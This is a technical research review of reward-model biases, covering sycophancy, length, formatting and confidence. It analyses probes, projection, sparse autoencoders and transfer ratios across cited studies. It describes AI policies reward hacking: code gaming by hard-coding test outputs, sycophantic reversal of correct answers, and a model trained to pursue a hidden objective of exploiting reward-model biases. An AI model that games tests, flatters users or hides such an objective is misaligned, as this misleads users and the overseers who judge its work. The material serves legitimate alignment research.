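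$$w \cdot d \;\longrightarrow\; w \cdot d - (w \cdot p)(p \cdot d)$$

The correction therefore carries over to the second feature only if the reward model gives weight to p and the two features overlap. In a two-dimensional example, suppose length shifts the hidden state by (1, 0) and detail shifts it by (0.8, 0.6), so the cosine between the shifts is 0.8. If the output weights are (0.5, 0.5), detail adds 0.7 to the score before the projection and 0.3 after it, a 57% reduction. If detail shifted the hidden state by (0, 1) instead, it would add 0.5 both before and after the projection.

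### Splitting sycophancy

Researchers have separated sycophancy into distinct behaviors more thoroughly than any other bias family, though mainly in chat models. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* compares three behaviors: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. The experiments used simple arithmetic and factual questions that the model could reliably answer on its own. In Qwen3-30B, the cosine between the directions for the two kinds of agreement fell from about 0.99 in the early layers to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose partway back. The cosine between the direction for praise and the direction for either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 throughout.

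Steering gave similar results. Averaged over layers, adding the false-agreement direction to Qwen3-30B changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points and the rates of the other two behaviors by at most 1.0 point each. The praise direction was less selective in Llama-3.1-8B, where it changed praise by 38.8 points and another behavior by 7.9. On a harder set of questions about common misconceptions, steering against false agreement reduced it only from 49.8% to 45.3%, while true agreement went from 6.2% to 6.0%.

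The evidence for separating praise from agreement is good, at least in chat models. The evidence for two kinds of agreement has another possible explanation. Suppose the model has one direction **a** for agreeing with the user and a perpendicular direction **t** for giving a correct answer. False agreement then lies along **a** − **t** and true agreement along **a** + **t**, and their cosine is

$$\frac{|a|^2 - |t|^2}{|a|^2 + |t|^2}$$

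A single tendency to agree could produce two nearly perpendicular directions. The cosine would fall from 0.99 to 0.07 if the correctness signal grew from 7% to 93% of the strength of the agreement signal. Steering would also look selective, because adding **a** − **t** pushes the model both to agree and to be wrong. These pushes reinforce each other when the user is wrong and oppose each other when the user is right.

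Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, divided agreement differently, into giving way on facts and on opinions. In their test conversations, a user made a false claim or stated a strong opinion, the assistant disagreed, and the user pushed back with a stock phrase such as "That's plain wrong." GPT-5 then labeled whether the studied model gave way in its next reply. For each model and each kind of sycophancy, they kept 500 replies that gave way and 500 that did not, with the average conversation length balanced. They then tested whether a probe or steering direction from one kind worked on the other.

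| Measure | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on facts, probe trained on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| AUROC on facts, probe trained on opinions | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| AUROC on opinions, probe trained on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| AUROC on opinions, probe trained on facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Cosine between the steering directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| Largest change in factual sycophancy, own direction | 68 points | 22 points |
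| Largest change in factual sycophancy, other direction | 64 points | 11 points |
| Largest change in opinion sycophancy, own direction | 80 points | 59 points |
| Largest change in opinion sycophancy, other direction | 82 points | 19 points |

On these figures, the two kinds are nearly one bias in Gemma and largely separate in Llama. The distinction also had some practical value in Llama. Baez and colleagues could reduce opinion sycophancy to 14% with one combined direction, and to 7% with two directions at separately chosen strengths, before the quality of the replies suffered too much.

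The result for Gemma may partly reflect the wording of its replies. A simple classifier using only the words of the replies reached an AUROC of 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions, almost as high as the probes. In the published examples, Gemma gives in on a fact with "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" and on an opinion with "You're right to push back." If it uses such phrases in both settings, a probe that detects them would transfer well whether or not the two kinds of sycophancy have a common cause. Llama's replies were harder to classify from words alone, with AUROCs of 0.88 on facts and 0.84 on opinions.

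Baez and colleagues also trained probes to tell factual sycophancy from opinion sycophancy. The probes were essentially perfect in both models, even though a single direction steers both kinds of sycophancy in Gemma. Conversations about facts differ from conversations about opinions in many ways, and a probe can use any of those differences. Being able to tell two biases apart is therefore very weak evidence that they are distinct.

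A broader study also found that the overlap depends on the model. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined seven kinds of misleading cue in multiple-choice prompts, using five families of chat models. A direction for one bias usually worked for the same bias on datasets not used to build it, with average AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.82. Overlap between different biases was strongest in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and Mistral, and not statistically significant in Llama or OLMo. Directions differed even between two cues that look very similar, one in which the user suggests a wrong answer and one in which the prompt makes it appear that the model has already given one. In Llama, these two directions were partly opposite.

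These findings may not carry over to reward models, even those built on the same Llama model. Gupta and colleagues compared each chat model with its earlier version, before developers tuned it to follow instructions and human preferences. In four of the five families, the earlier version followed the cues less than 4% as often as the chat model did, and its hidden states contained much weaker signals of them. If tuning largely shapes these directions, training a model to score responses could arrange them differently.

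### Removing one direction from a reward model

Fein and colleagues tried projection on the five reward models from their behavioral tests. Removing one or a few directions largely corrected the biases they class as low-complexity: length, expressed uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list. It did not do so for the biases they class as high-complexity, which are agreement with the user and model style (a tendency to score a response differently because it resembles the writing of a particular language model).

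The length and uncertainty corrections worked well. For the AllenAI model, accuracy on the expanded correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while accuracy on the original ones barely changed. The penalty for hedging almost disappeared, falling to between −3.6 and 1.8 points across the models. The position correction had mixed results. On multiple-choice mathematics, it cut DeBERTa's variation in accuracy across positions from 27.7 points to 4.3, but had almost no effect on Skywork-Llama-8B.

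For agreement, the projection did more harm than good. Averaged over the five models and four sets of questions, agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 44% to 38%, while agreement with correct suggestions, on questions that the reward model got wrong by itself, fell from 51% to 27%. The worst case was the AllenAI model on mathematics, where agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7% and agreement with correct ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

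This failure does not show that agreement lacks a direction. The probe contrasted answers that matched the user's suggestion with answers that did not, whether or not the suggestion was right, so removing the direction it found was unlikely to affect only agreement with wrong suggestions. The corrections for length and hedging were mainly meant to make the reward model less sensitive to a feature, while the correction for agreement was meant to keep the sensitivity when the user is right and remove it when the user is wrong. The division therefore partly reflects these different criteria for a successful correction.

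Fein and colleagues' second kind of evidence for the division comes from iterative nullspace projection. They trained a linear classifier on the reward model's hidden states, removed the direction it used, and trained another on what remained. If one direction contains nearly all the linear information about a bias, the second classifier should do little better than guessing. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five reward models.

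| Bias | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Uncertainty | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Agreement with wrong or right suggestions | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

These results only partly support the division. As with position, a linear classifier detects model style moderately well, and removing one direction eliminates most of the signal. By this check alone, style would belong with the biases that a single direction describes fairly well. Length is classed as low-complexity, yet it retains the most signal after one direction is removed, with an AUROC of 0.77 in the smallest Skywork model.

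The sycophancy row differs because there was little to remove. The classifier had to distinguish agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with right ones, and in four of the five reward models its AUROC was 0.61 or lower. Fein and colleagues take this as a sign that the two share a direction. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* reports AUROCs above 0.97 for the same distinction in the middle layers of a chat model. The reward models may lack the distinction, but the studies also differ in other ways. Fein and colleagues used the final layer, and in the chat model the two directions had partly converged again by the late layers. Fein and colleagues also used harder questions, so the reward models may often have been unable to identify the right suggestions.

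Even a clean division of this kind would not be a good basis for bias families. Length, hedging and position all respond to projection, but each needed its own labeled examples and its own direction or set of directions, so there is no reason here to expect that correcting length would also correct hedging. The grouping also depends on the correction method. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* uses a single training method for length, sycophancy and formatting, in each case reducing the information the hidden states carry about a labeled attribute. Grouping biases by that method would put length and sycophancy in the same family, whereas grouping them by projection separates them.

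The division is more useful as a rough measure of how hard a bias is to remove. If all the trained and withheld biases are easy to remove with one direction, success on a withheld bias gives little reason to expect success on wrongful agreement, where the right correction depends on the facts.

### Formatting in a sparse autoencoder

Probes can only find features that someone has already labeled. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions without labels, and rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few of them. A common training objective is

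$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |f_j|$$

where ĥ is the reconstructed hidden state and fⱼ is the strength of dictionary entry j. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most entries at zero. Researchers label an entry by reading the texts that activate it most. Two features with separate entries are separable in the dictionary, but a larger dictionary can divide the same information more finely, so this tool doesn't settle the right granularity either. *SAFER* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to a reward model's hidden states to find features related to safety.

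Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, used them to study formatting. They had a language model write 500 pairs of responses, one with Markdown and one without. Both responses in a pair had the same wording, which avoids the added detail that affected the length probe. They ranked the dictionary entries by how strongly and consistently Markdown activated them, then set the top ten to zero while the reward model scored responses.

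The entries separate formatting into narrow types. One in layer 3 responds to bold markers, another in the same layer to both bold and italic markers, and a third to the symbols that separate lines in code comments. An entry in layer 1 mixes formatting with subject matter, since it responds to headings and code blocks mainly in software documentation. Most of the top 100 entries were in layers 1 to 3. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* similarly found the neurons most correlated with its five style features mainly in early layers. Correcting all five features at once unexpectedly caused a slight drop in accuracy on pairs where the better response had fewer paragraph breaks, and the paper suggests that the corrections may interact.

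Sun and colleagues searched only layers 0 to 9 because their autoencoders, which came from the original Llama model, reconstructed the reward models' hidden states poorly after layer 9. Gupta and colleagues found that the signals of misleading cues in chat models peaked between 55% and 74% of the way through the network. A search limited to the early layers could easily miss sycophancy, and possibly a preference for good organization too.

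On RM-Bench, zeroing the ten entries raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. It lowered accuracy by 5.1 points when the correct answer did, and by about one point when the styles matched. In a smaller test, Sun and colleagues added polite phrases to wrong answers, which reduced one reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. Zeroing a new set of entries for politeness, found from new pairs, raised it to 66.0%. The test therefore shows that the tool can be reused, but not that a formatting correction generalizes to politeness.

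Sun and colleagues took the entries they had found in a Skywork model and zeroed the same entries in other reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B, with very different effects. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, accuracy rose by 28.4 points in the Tulu reward model but by only 1.3 points in one of the AllenAI models. When both answers had the same style, accuracy in the Tulu model fell from 73.8% to 63.4%. These models apparently represent Markdown in similar ways but give it different weight, and the Tulu model may also use some of the same entries to judge clarity. We therefore can't reliably predict what a reward model rewards from what it represents.

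Sun and colleagues also argue that a sparse autoencoder is necessary. When they instead subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain hidden states from every response, overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%. They attribute the drop to formatting being mixed with content. But they made the same subtraction from responses that had no Markdown, and in several layers at once, which probably pushed the hidden states well outside their normal range. Fein and colleagues removed only the part of each hidden state that lay along the probe, and only at the final layer. Their length correction reduced average accuracy on a general benchmark from 70.1% to 69.3%, so a correction based on a difference of means can be usable.

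### How training can link separate directions

Perpendicular directions guarantee independence only for a narrow correction such as projection at the last layer. Most debiasing methods retrain the reward model on pairs of responses, and then the result also depends on the pairs. With a linear output layer and the usual loss, one training step changes the output weights by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(1 - P)\,(h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}})$$

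where η is the step size and P is the probability the model already gives to the preferred response. Suppose firmness and agreement have perpendicular directions, and a developer trains against firmness with pairs in which the rejected response is firm and the preferred one is tentative. If the responses differ in nothing else, the step lowers the weight on firmness and leaves the weight on agreement alone. If the rejected responses also agree with the user more often, the same training lowers both weights.

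Agreement looks like a separate bias in one case and a relabeled variant in the other, even though the reward model and its directions are the same in both. Such correlations are common in real preference data. Lamparth and colleagues expect a correction for length to interact most with sycophancy and expressed confidence, whatever the angles between their directions. Full training also changes the earlier layers, so directions that start perpendicular may not stay perpendicular.

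## Training against one bias and testing on another

The surest way to find out whether a correction carries over to a second bias is to make the correction and measure both biases afterwards, because internal directions are not enough to determine this. Few studies have done so, and most of their results could reflect either real generalization or overlap between the biases.

### The transfer ratio

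Let M_B be a measure of bias B on which lower is better, such as a flip rate. The transfer ratio from bias A to bias B is the improvement on B from training against A, divided by the improvement on B from training against B itself:

$$T_{A \to B} = \frac{M_B(\text{no correction}) - M_B(\text{trained against } A)}{M_B(\text{no correction}) - M_B(\text{trained against } B)}$$

A ratio of 0 means that training against A did not reduce B, and a ratio of 1 means that it reduced B as much as direct training did. A negative ratio means that B grew, as expressed confidence has done under a length penalty. The ratio is meaningless when direct training barely works. For example, the effect of Bharadwaj and colleagues' sycophancy correction is too small and uncertain to divide by.

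A high ratio can also arise without any generalization. In the earlier example of a score aL + bD, where length and detail correlate at ρ, removing the length term lowers the slope on detail alone by aρ, and removing the detail term lowers it by b. The same reasoning applies in the other direction, so

$$T_{L \to D} = \frac{a\rho}{b}, \qquad T_{D \to L} = \frac{b\rho}{a}$$

If the two weights are equal, both ratios equal ρ. Two separate biases whose features correlate at 0.9 would therefore have ratios of 0.9 in both directions, even if each correction removed only one term. Holding the other feature fixed would make both ratios 0.

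### Sycophancy, length and code gaming

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) report the fullest set of transfer results in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained a policy to earn high scores from a fixed reward model and picked out responses whose high scores seemed undeserved. They trained a small network, the detector, to tell these responses from ones that people preferred. The detector reads the reward model's hidden state just before the output layer and estimates the probability p that a response is genuinely good.

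When they later trained a new policy, they multiplied each score by p raised to a power, usually 2. With a power of 2, a response with p = 0.9 keeps 81% of its score, and one with p = 0.2 keeps 4%.

Beigi and colleagues built separate detectors for sycophancy, length and code gaming, and used each detector against all three behaviors. They measured sycophancy as how often the policy gave up correct answers when the user disagreed, and length as the average number of tokens. Code gaming means passing a programming task's visible tests by cheating, for instance by writing the expected outputs into the program.

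| Detector trained on | Sycophancy | Length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

The sycophancy detector cut length by 169 tokens and the length detector cut it by 185, so the transfer ratio from sycophancy to length is 169/185, or 0.91. The length detector cut the sycophancy rate by 30.3 points and the sycophancy detector cut it by 34.0, so the ratio from length to sycophancy is 30.3/34.0, or 0.89. Both ratios are uncertain. For example, an error of two points in one sycophancy rate would change the second ratio by about 0.06.

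The next table gives all six ratios. Its last row uses a different experiment from the same study, in which the only protection was a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. That penalty targets no bias, and its row shows how much a general restraint on training achieves compared with a detector built for each behavior. (Those results are for Llama-2-7B, whose sycophancy and code gaming rates before policy training match those in the transfer experiment.)

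| Correction | Ratio for sycophancy | Ratio for length | Ratio for code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on sycophancy | 1 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Detector trained on length | 0.89 | 1 | 0.23 |
| Detector trained on code gaming | 0.52 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Drift penalty only | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The sycophancy and length detectors did no better than the drift penalty against code gaming, and the code gaming detector did only slightly better than the penalty against sycophancy and length. Only the transfer between sycophancy and length went well beyond what a general restraint would produce.

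The detectors' accuracy is consistent with this. Each detector had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.84 on the behavior it was trained on. Detectors trained on sycophancy and tested on length, or the reverse, scored 0.75 to 0.77. When either the training or the test behavior was code gaming, AUROC fell to between 0.55 and 0.62. The code-gaming detector could barely recognize sycophancy but still achieved half the reduction in it that the sycophancy detector did, probably because multiplying every score by a number below 1 weakens the overall incentive to seek high scores.

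A transfer ratio should therefore come with a measure of response quality. A policy that was never trained against the reward model would have ratios above 1 for all three behaviors, because the starting model had a sycophancy rate of 36.2%, an average length of 148 tokens and a code gaming rate of 4.2%. It would also be much less helpful, since the starting model scored 41.3 on helpfulness. When Beigi and colleagues used the sycophancy detector against sycophancy, helpfulness barely fell, from 77.4 to 76.8, but they give no helpfulness scores for the transfer runs.

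### One family or real generalization

The high ratios between sycophancy and length have two plausible explanations.

One possibility is that sycophancy and length bias are a single family for this method. The policy that supplied the sycophancy examples could also have written longer answers, since a reward model with a length bias would have rewarded it for doing so. The sycophancy detector may then have learned from long answers, in which case length was not held out of its training data. Exploits did spread between behaviors in these experiments. A policy trained to exploit the reward model only on code gaming had a sycophancy rate of 58.7%, up from 36.2%, and one trained only on sycophancy gamed 28.3% of programming tasks, up from 4.2%.

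The detector may instead have learned what undeserved high scores have in common inside the reward model, regardless of which feature produced them. That would be real generalization, though apparently only from one chat behavior to another. Two findings are slight evidence against a simple overlap between sycophancy and length. In the Reddit responses that Lamparth and colleagues examined, sycophantic answers were shorter, so sycophantic answers are not always longer. Beigi and colleagues found that the gains from a larger network leveled off at 35 million parameters for detecting sycophancy and 25 million for detecting length.

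Both explanations predict a ratio near 1, so the ratio can't distinguish them. One test would be to retrain the sycophancy detector on good and exploitative responses of equal length. If the ratio for length stayed near 0.9, the detector could not have relied on word count. Beigi and colleagues drew both kinds of example from the same prompts but don't report matching their lengths. A control that removes only the trained bias would also help.

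For now, a researcher using this method should not train against sycophancy and then present length as an unknown bias. Code gaming is a more convincing held-out family, but the method showed no transfer to it beyond the effect of a drift penalty.

### A result whose sign depends on what counts as new

On the three biases it had not trained on, the bias detector that Yin and colleagues tested made the judges less accurate than plain prompting in five of nine cases. The table averages the change over the three judges for all seven biases, including the four trained ones. (Bandwagon is the appeal to majority opinion, and sentiment is positive framing. Position is answer order, scored as the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places.)

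| Bias | Used to train the detector | Average score with plain prompting | Change with the detector (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Yes | 88.5% | +6.3 |
| Bandwagon | Yes | 91.3% | +2.1 |
| Sentiment | Yes | 83.8% | +2.2 |
| Position | Yes | 83.7% | −10.8 |
| Authority | No | 67.0% | +6.5 |
| Confidence | No | 94.7% | −0.7 |
| Formatting | No | 94.7% | −2.1 |

Without authority, the average gain of 1.2 points on the untrained biases becomes a loss of 1.4.

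Authority and bandwagon both appeal to outside endorsement, so whether the detector generalized depends on whether they count as one family. If they do, authority was never held out, and the detector made judges slightly worse on everything that was new. If they are separate families, the detector generalized a little. Yin and colleagues treat authority as new, so grouping it with bandwagon is an inference from how the tests work, not one of their findings.

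The size of the improvement is compatible with a single family. The gain on authority was much larger in absolute terms than the gain on bandwagon because the judges had far more errors to correct on authority. The detector removed about 20% of the errors on authority and 25% of those on bandwagon, compared with 55% on verbosity. These figures don't prove a common cause, since the detector also removed 14% of the errors on sentiment, and the overlap with verbosity remains another possible explanation.

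Other boundaries would change the average too. Grouping formatting with verbosity, on the grounds that headings and step labels add words, would exclude formatting and leave an average gain of 2.9 points on authority and confidence. That grouping has less evidence behind it, because the detector helped on verbosity but hurt on formatting, even though both tests use school mathematics problems.

The losses on confidence are too small to mean much. Each test had 500 questions, so a fall of one percentage point is five answers. The judges were already close to the maximum score. The losses on formatting are more consistent, at 13, 6 and 13 answers for the three judges.

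The result for position complicates any conclusion about generalization. The detector had trained on position bias, yet it made all three judges less consistent in position tests, one by 23 points, so a method can evidently fail on a bias for reasons other than not having seen it in training. Calculating a transfer ratio for authority, confidence or formatting would require a detector trained on that bias. Yin and colleagues did not train any, though they expect that such a detector would do better.

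Yin and colleagues did run an experiment that permits a similar comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed its own verdicts, either with the relevant bias named or with only a general request to look for "any systematic bias". On authority, where this judge made the most mistakes, the general request raised accuracy by 2.0 points and the specific one by 5.6, so the general gain was 0.36 times the specific gain. This ratio was 0.17 for verbosity, 0 for bandwagon, and about 1.1 for position and sentiment. They conclude that the general request is nearly as effective, but these results support that for only some of the biases.

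### What RRM saw without naming it

Some training methods also don't name any bias, so their developers can describe every bias in a test as unknown to the method. Judging such a test requires checking what varied in the training pairs.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, start from the idea that real quality depends on the prompt, while what they call artifacts depend on the responses alone. To stop a reward model from relying on artifacts, they show it responses under the wrong prompts:

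1. Take a prompt with its preferred and rejected responses.
2. Add the responses from two other randomly chosen examples, which makes six responses, two on topic and four off topic.
3. Pair each on-topic response with each off-topic one and label the on-topic response as better. This gives eight pairs.
4. Pair the off-topic responses with each other and label each pair a tie. This gives six pairs.

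The tied pairs are meant to remove artifacts. With a score difference of Δ, a standard loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

which is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. If one off-topic response is 300 words longer than the other and the reward model pays for words, training on the tie reduces that payment.

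This covers every feature that varies among the responses in the dataset. Liu, Xiong and colleagues mention length, bold type, bullet points and stock openings such as "Sure, here is the response:". None of these can be a held-out family for RRM, because the tied pairs already vary all of them.

But the method may not remove a bias even if the training data includes the relevant feature. All the tied responses are off topic, so a reward model could learn to ignore length in irrelevant answers and still reward it in relevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues, who use similar ties, explain that the ties teach a reward model to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant. A policy in training nearly always writes relevant answers, so a formatting bias limited to those answers would still affect it.

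A test of length bias supports this concern. Srivastava and colleagues selected 1,105 pairs from RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, in which the correct response was at least 20 tokens shorter than the wrong one. An ordinary reward model chose correctly in 65.3% of these pairs, and one trained with RRM did so in 68.6%. The gain is small given that length varied throughout the tied pairs.

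RRM is also limited in handling sycophancy. Whether a response agrees with the user depends on what the user said, so under RRM's assumptions agreement counts as real quality rather than an artifact. Swapping the prompt also removes the opinion that the response agreed with. General praise such as "Great question!" reads the same under any prompt, so the tied pairs would discourage it. False agreement is therefore a reasonable family to withhold from RRM, but general praise is not, which is another reason to treat them as separate families.

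### What Crome edited

Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, adds pairs that differ in quality. For each question, a language model lists five attributes that a good answer should have. It then rewrites the rejected response to improve one attribute at a time, and the preferred response to make one attribute worse. Crome labels the better version in each pair as preferred. It also places some pairs under unrelated questions and labels them as ties. Crome keeps only the pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks incorrectly or with low confidence.

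Some of the attributes the method edits are also features that researchers use to test for bias, even though the method doesn't require a list of biases. In the one fully worked example, the user asks for a table of two causes of global warming, and the five attributes are accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. To make the preferred response less concise, the language model repeated points and ended with "basically, global warming has many causes". The reward model then learned to score this padded version below the original, which directly trained it against a length bias.

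In ten other published examples, the language model that built Crome's main dataset listed conciseness three more times and confidence once. Improving an answer's confidence presumably means making it firmer, so training on such a pair would strengthen a confidence bias. Anyone who wants to hold out confidence as a test for Crome would have to remove these pairs from the training data first, and should not assume that they helped.

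On the 1,105 pairs with a shorter correct response, Crome was right 83.1% of the time, 14.5 points more than RRM. Its advantage over the whole benchmark was 5.3 points, so it improved particularly on length. The result may be evidence that Crome puts content before verbosity, as Srivastava and colleagues present it, but it is weak evidence about unnamed biases because the conciseness edits had already trained the reward model to score padded responses lower. Crome did not simply learn to prefer short answers, since the winning and losing responses in its edited pairs were usually about the same length.

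reWordBench is a better test of new biases. It alters the prompts and responses of RewardBench in ways that mostly preserve their meaning. Crome's edits are unlikely to have included some of these alterations, such as adding a random Twitter handle, putting spaces around punctuation, or replacing letters with identical-looking ones from another alphabet. On each of these three, Crome was about 8 points more accurate than RRM.

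Part of that gain reflects general accuracy, since Crome was 5.3 points ahead on the unaltered benchmark. A fairer comparison is how much accuracy each method loses when the text changes. The ordinary reward model lost 21.8% of its RewardBench score, RRM lost 21.5% and Crome lost 19.8%. By this measure, Crome is only slightly more robust than the ordinary model, which has no protection.

Crome looks better on the average over all 23 alterations, where it was 9.1 points ahead of RRM, but about 60% of that lead comes from three alterations that put known jailbreak instructions in front of harmful requests. Crome's edits probably taught the reward model more about safety, since its improved versions of rejected responses refused harmful requests somewhat more often than the originally preferred responses (21% against 17%). On one alteration, which appends other code to a programming answer,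 Crome was 31 points worse than RRM.

Crome's tied pairs also seem to contribute little to robustness. Without them, Crome beat RRM by 9.2 points on reWordBench, compared with 8.1 with them, although the ties helped on RewardBench. Most of the robustness gain apparently came from the edits to specific attributes, so the list of attributes matters for deciding what Crome was trained on.

Sycophancy would be a more informative family to withhold from Crome. Srivastava and colleagues had a language model rate the edited responses for sycophancy, and it remained low after the edits, so the training pairs contained little information about it. They do not report testing the finished reward model for sycophancy.

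### Anthropic's split of 52 biases

The most explicit division of reward model biases into trained and held-out sets comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025 work at Anthropic by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They wanted a language model that would do whatever it believed reward models favored, so that other teams could practice uncovering this hidden aim. Their experiment measures how exploiting some biases spreads to others, rather than how correcting them does, but it involves the same problem of deciding which biases count as new.

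"Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" describes an experiment with 52 invented biases. Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained on about 523,000 synthetic documents that described the biases as real, and then trained to exploit 47 of them, with the other five held out. The 47 trained biases include 15 about programming languages, such as a preference for one style of variable name in Python, and seven about answers in particular human languages. Most of the rest concern a topic or a type of request, such as adding chocolate to recipes even when it doesn't suit the dish.

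The next table pairs each held-out bias with the trained one that seems closest. The pairing is a judgment based on the published descriptions.

| Held-out bias | Similar trained bias |
|---|---|
| Name a color in Spanish answers | Use many exclamation marks in Portuguese answers |
| Compliment the user in Chinese answers | Ask the user for a tip in German answers |
| Urge the user to report crimes to 911 in answers about law | Urge the user to vote in answers about politics |
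| Avoid mentioning climate change in answers about the environment | Avoid advising a doctor's visit in answers about health |
| Add rhymes about the task after a poem | Claim to have enjoyed the text when summarizing it |

The held-out biases reward specific behaviors that none of the 47 trained biases reward, such as using color words or rhymes. But the two sets are broadly similar, because nearly every bias in both has the form "in this kind of answer, do this odd thing". Several also share a more specific pattern, such as giving the user unrequested civic advice.

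Marks and colleagues removed every training example in which a held-out bias could have applied, whether or not the model had exploited it. For the color bias, this meant deleting all the Spanish answers. This rule and a filter for answers that revealed the hidden aim together reduced the examples from 98,211 to 74,177. Researchers studying reward model corrections could adopt the same rule. To withhold a formatting bias, for example, they would drop every training pair in which either response contains Markdown, not only the pairs built to test formatting.

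The model exploited the held-out biases anyway. At the end of document training, it exploited the trained biases in 21% of the cases where they applied, and the held-out biases in 20%. By the end of the whole process, those rates had risen to 37% and 45%.

This is strong transfer, but the model had already seen each held-out bias named and described in the synthetic documents, which covered all 52. Training on the other 47 taught it to act on such descriptions. Marks and colleagues therefore ran a second test with biases that were on neither list, such as a preference for unnecessary code blocks. They put a news article describing the new bias in the prompt and asked the model about a different article. The model's tendency to adopt the new bias also rose over training.

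These biases are connected by the model's belief that reward models favor them. A color word in a Spanish answer and a variable name in a Python program have no feature in common and almost never appear together, so neither feature correlations nor crossed edits would have linked them. Having unrelated features therefore does not make a family new to a method that has already been exposed to a description of it. This applies to any correction that uses a language model to write its training pairs or critiques, because the model's training data probably included descriptions of length bias and sycophancy.

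## What happens to untreated biases when a policy is trained

Most of the tests described so far score a fixed collection of responses. A policy in training generates its own responses, so two biases that look separate on a fixed collection can affect each other during training, even if correcting one leaves the reward model's weight on the other unchanged.

### How a correction moves an untreated feature

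Lamparth and colleagues base their analysis on the ideal result of training with a drift penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\tilde{R}(x, y)/\beta\right)$$

Here π_ref is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, if one response scores a point higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by about 2.7.

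Suppose the score is aL + bC, where L is length and C is confidence. Among the starting model's responses, both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. Training then shifts average confidence by

$$\frac{b + a\rho}{\beta}$$

A correction that removes the length term reduces this to b/β. Average confidence therefore moves by −aρ/β, although the weight b has not changed.

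The expression b + aρ appeared earlier as the slope on a single feature, where it misrepresented the reward model's weights, but here it describes a real change in behavior. With a = 0.5, b = 0.3, ρ = −0.4 and β = 1, training raises confidence by 0.1 before the correction and by 0.3 after it. Confident answers tended to be short, so the reward for length had limited the increase in confidence. If the correlation is positive, as it usually is between length and detail, the same correction makes the policy's answers less detailed.

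The correlation among the policy's own responses is the one that matters. It may differ from the correlation in a test set, and it can change during training. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) describes using length penalties to train reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Early in training, shorter responses were more often correct, but this correlation weakened as training went on.

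### A length penalty that affected confidence

Lamparth and colleagues tested for this kind of side effect in an ordinary training run. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward model was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Llama. For each prompt from UltraFeedback, the policy wrote four responses, and each update favored the ones that scored above the average of the four. The researchers subtracted λ points from the score for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They trained four policies at each setting, each for 600 steps with a different random seed.

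They then tested the policies on new data. Each policy gave free-form answers to 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and stated the probability that each answer was right. The AUROC in the table measures how well those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. The last row gives the share of correct answers that the policy abandoned when the user questioned them, a measure of sycophancy.

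| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

At λ = 8, the policies were significantly more confident than at λ = 0, less accurate on TriviaQA, and worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Training without the penalty left all three measures close to the starting model's, so the penalty caused the changes. MMLU accuracy and sycophancy did not change significantly.

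Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes extra words, and that reward models already favor unhedged answers. They call the result reward bias substitution, meaning that the policy exploits another bias when a correction suppresses the first.

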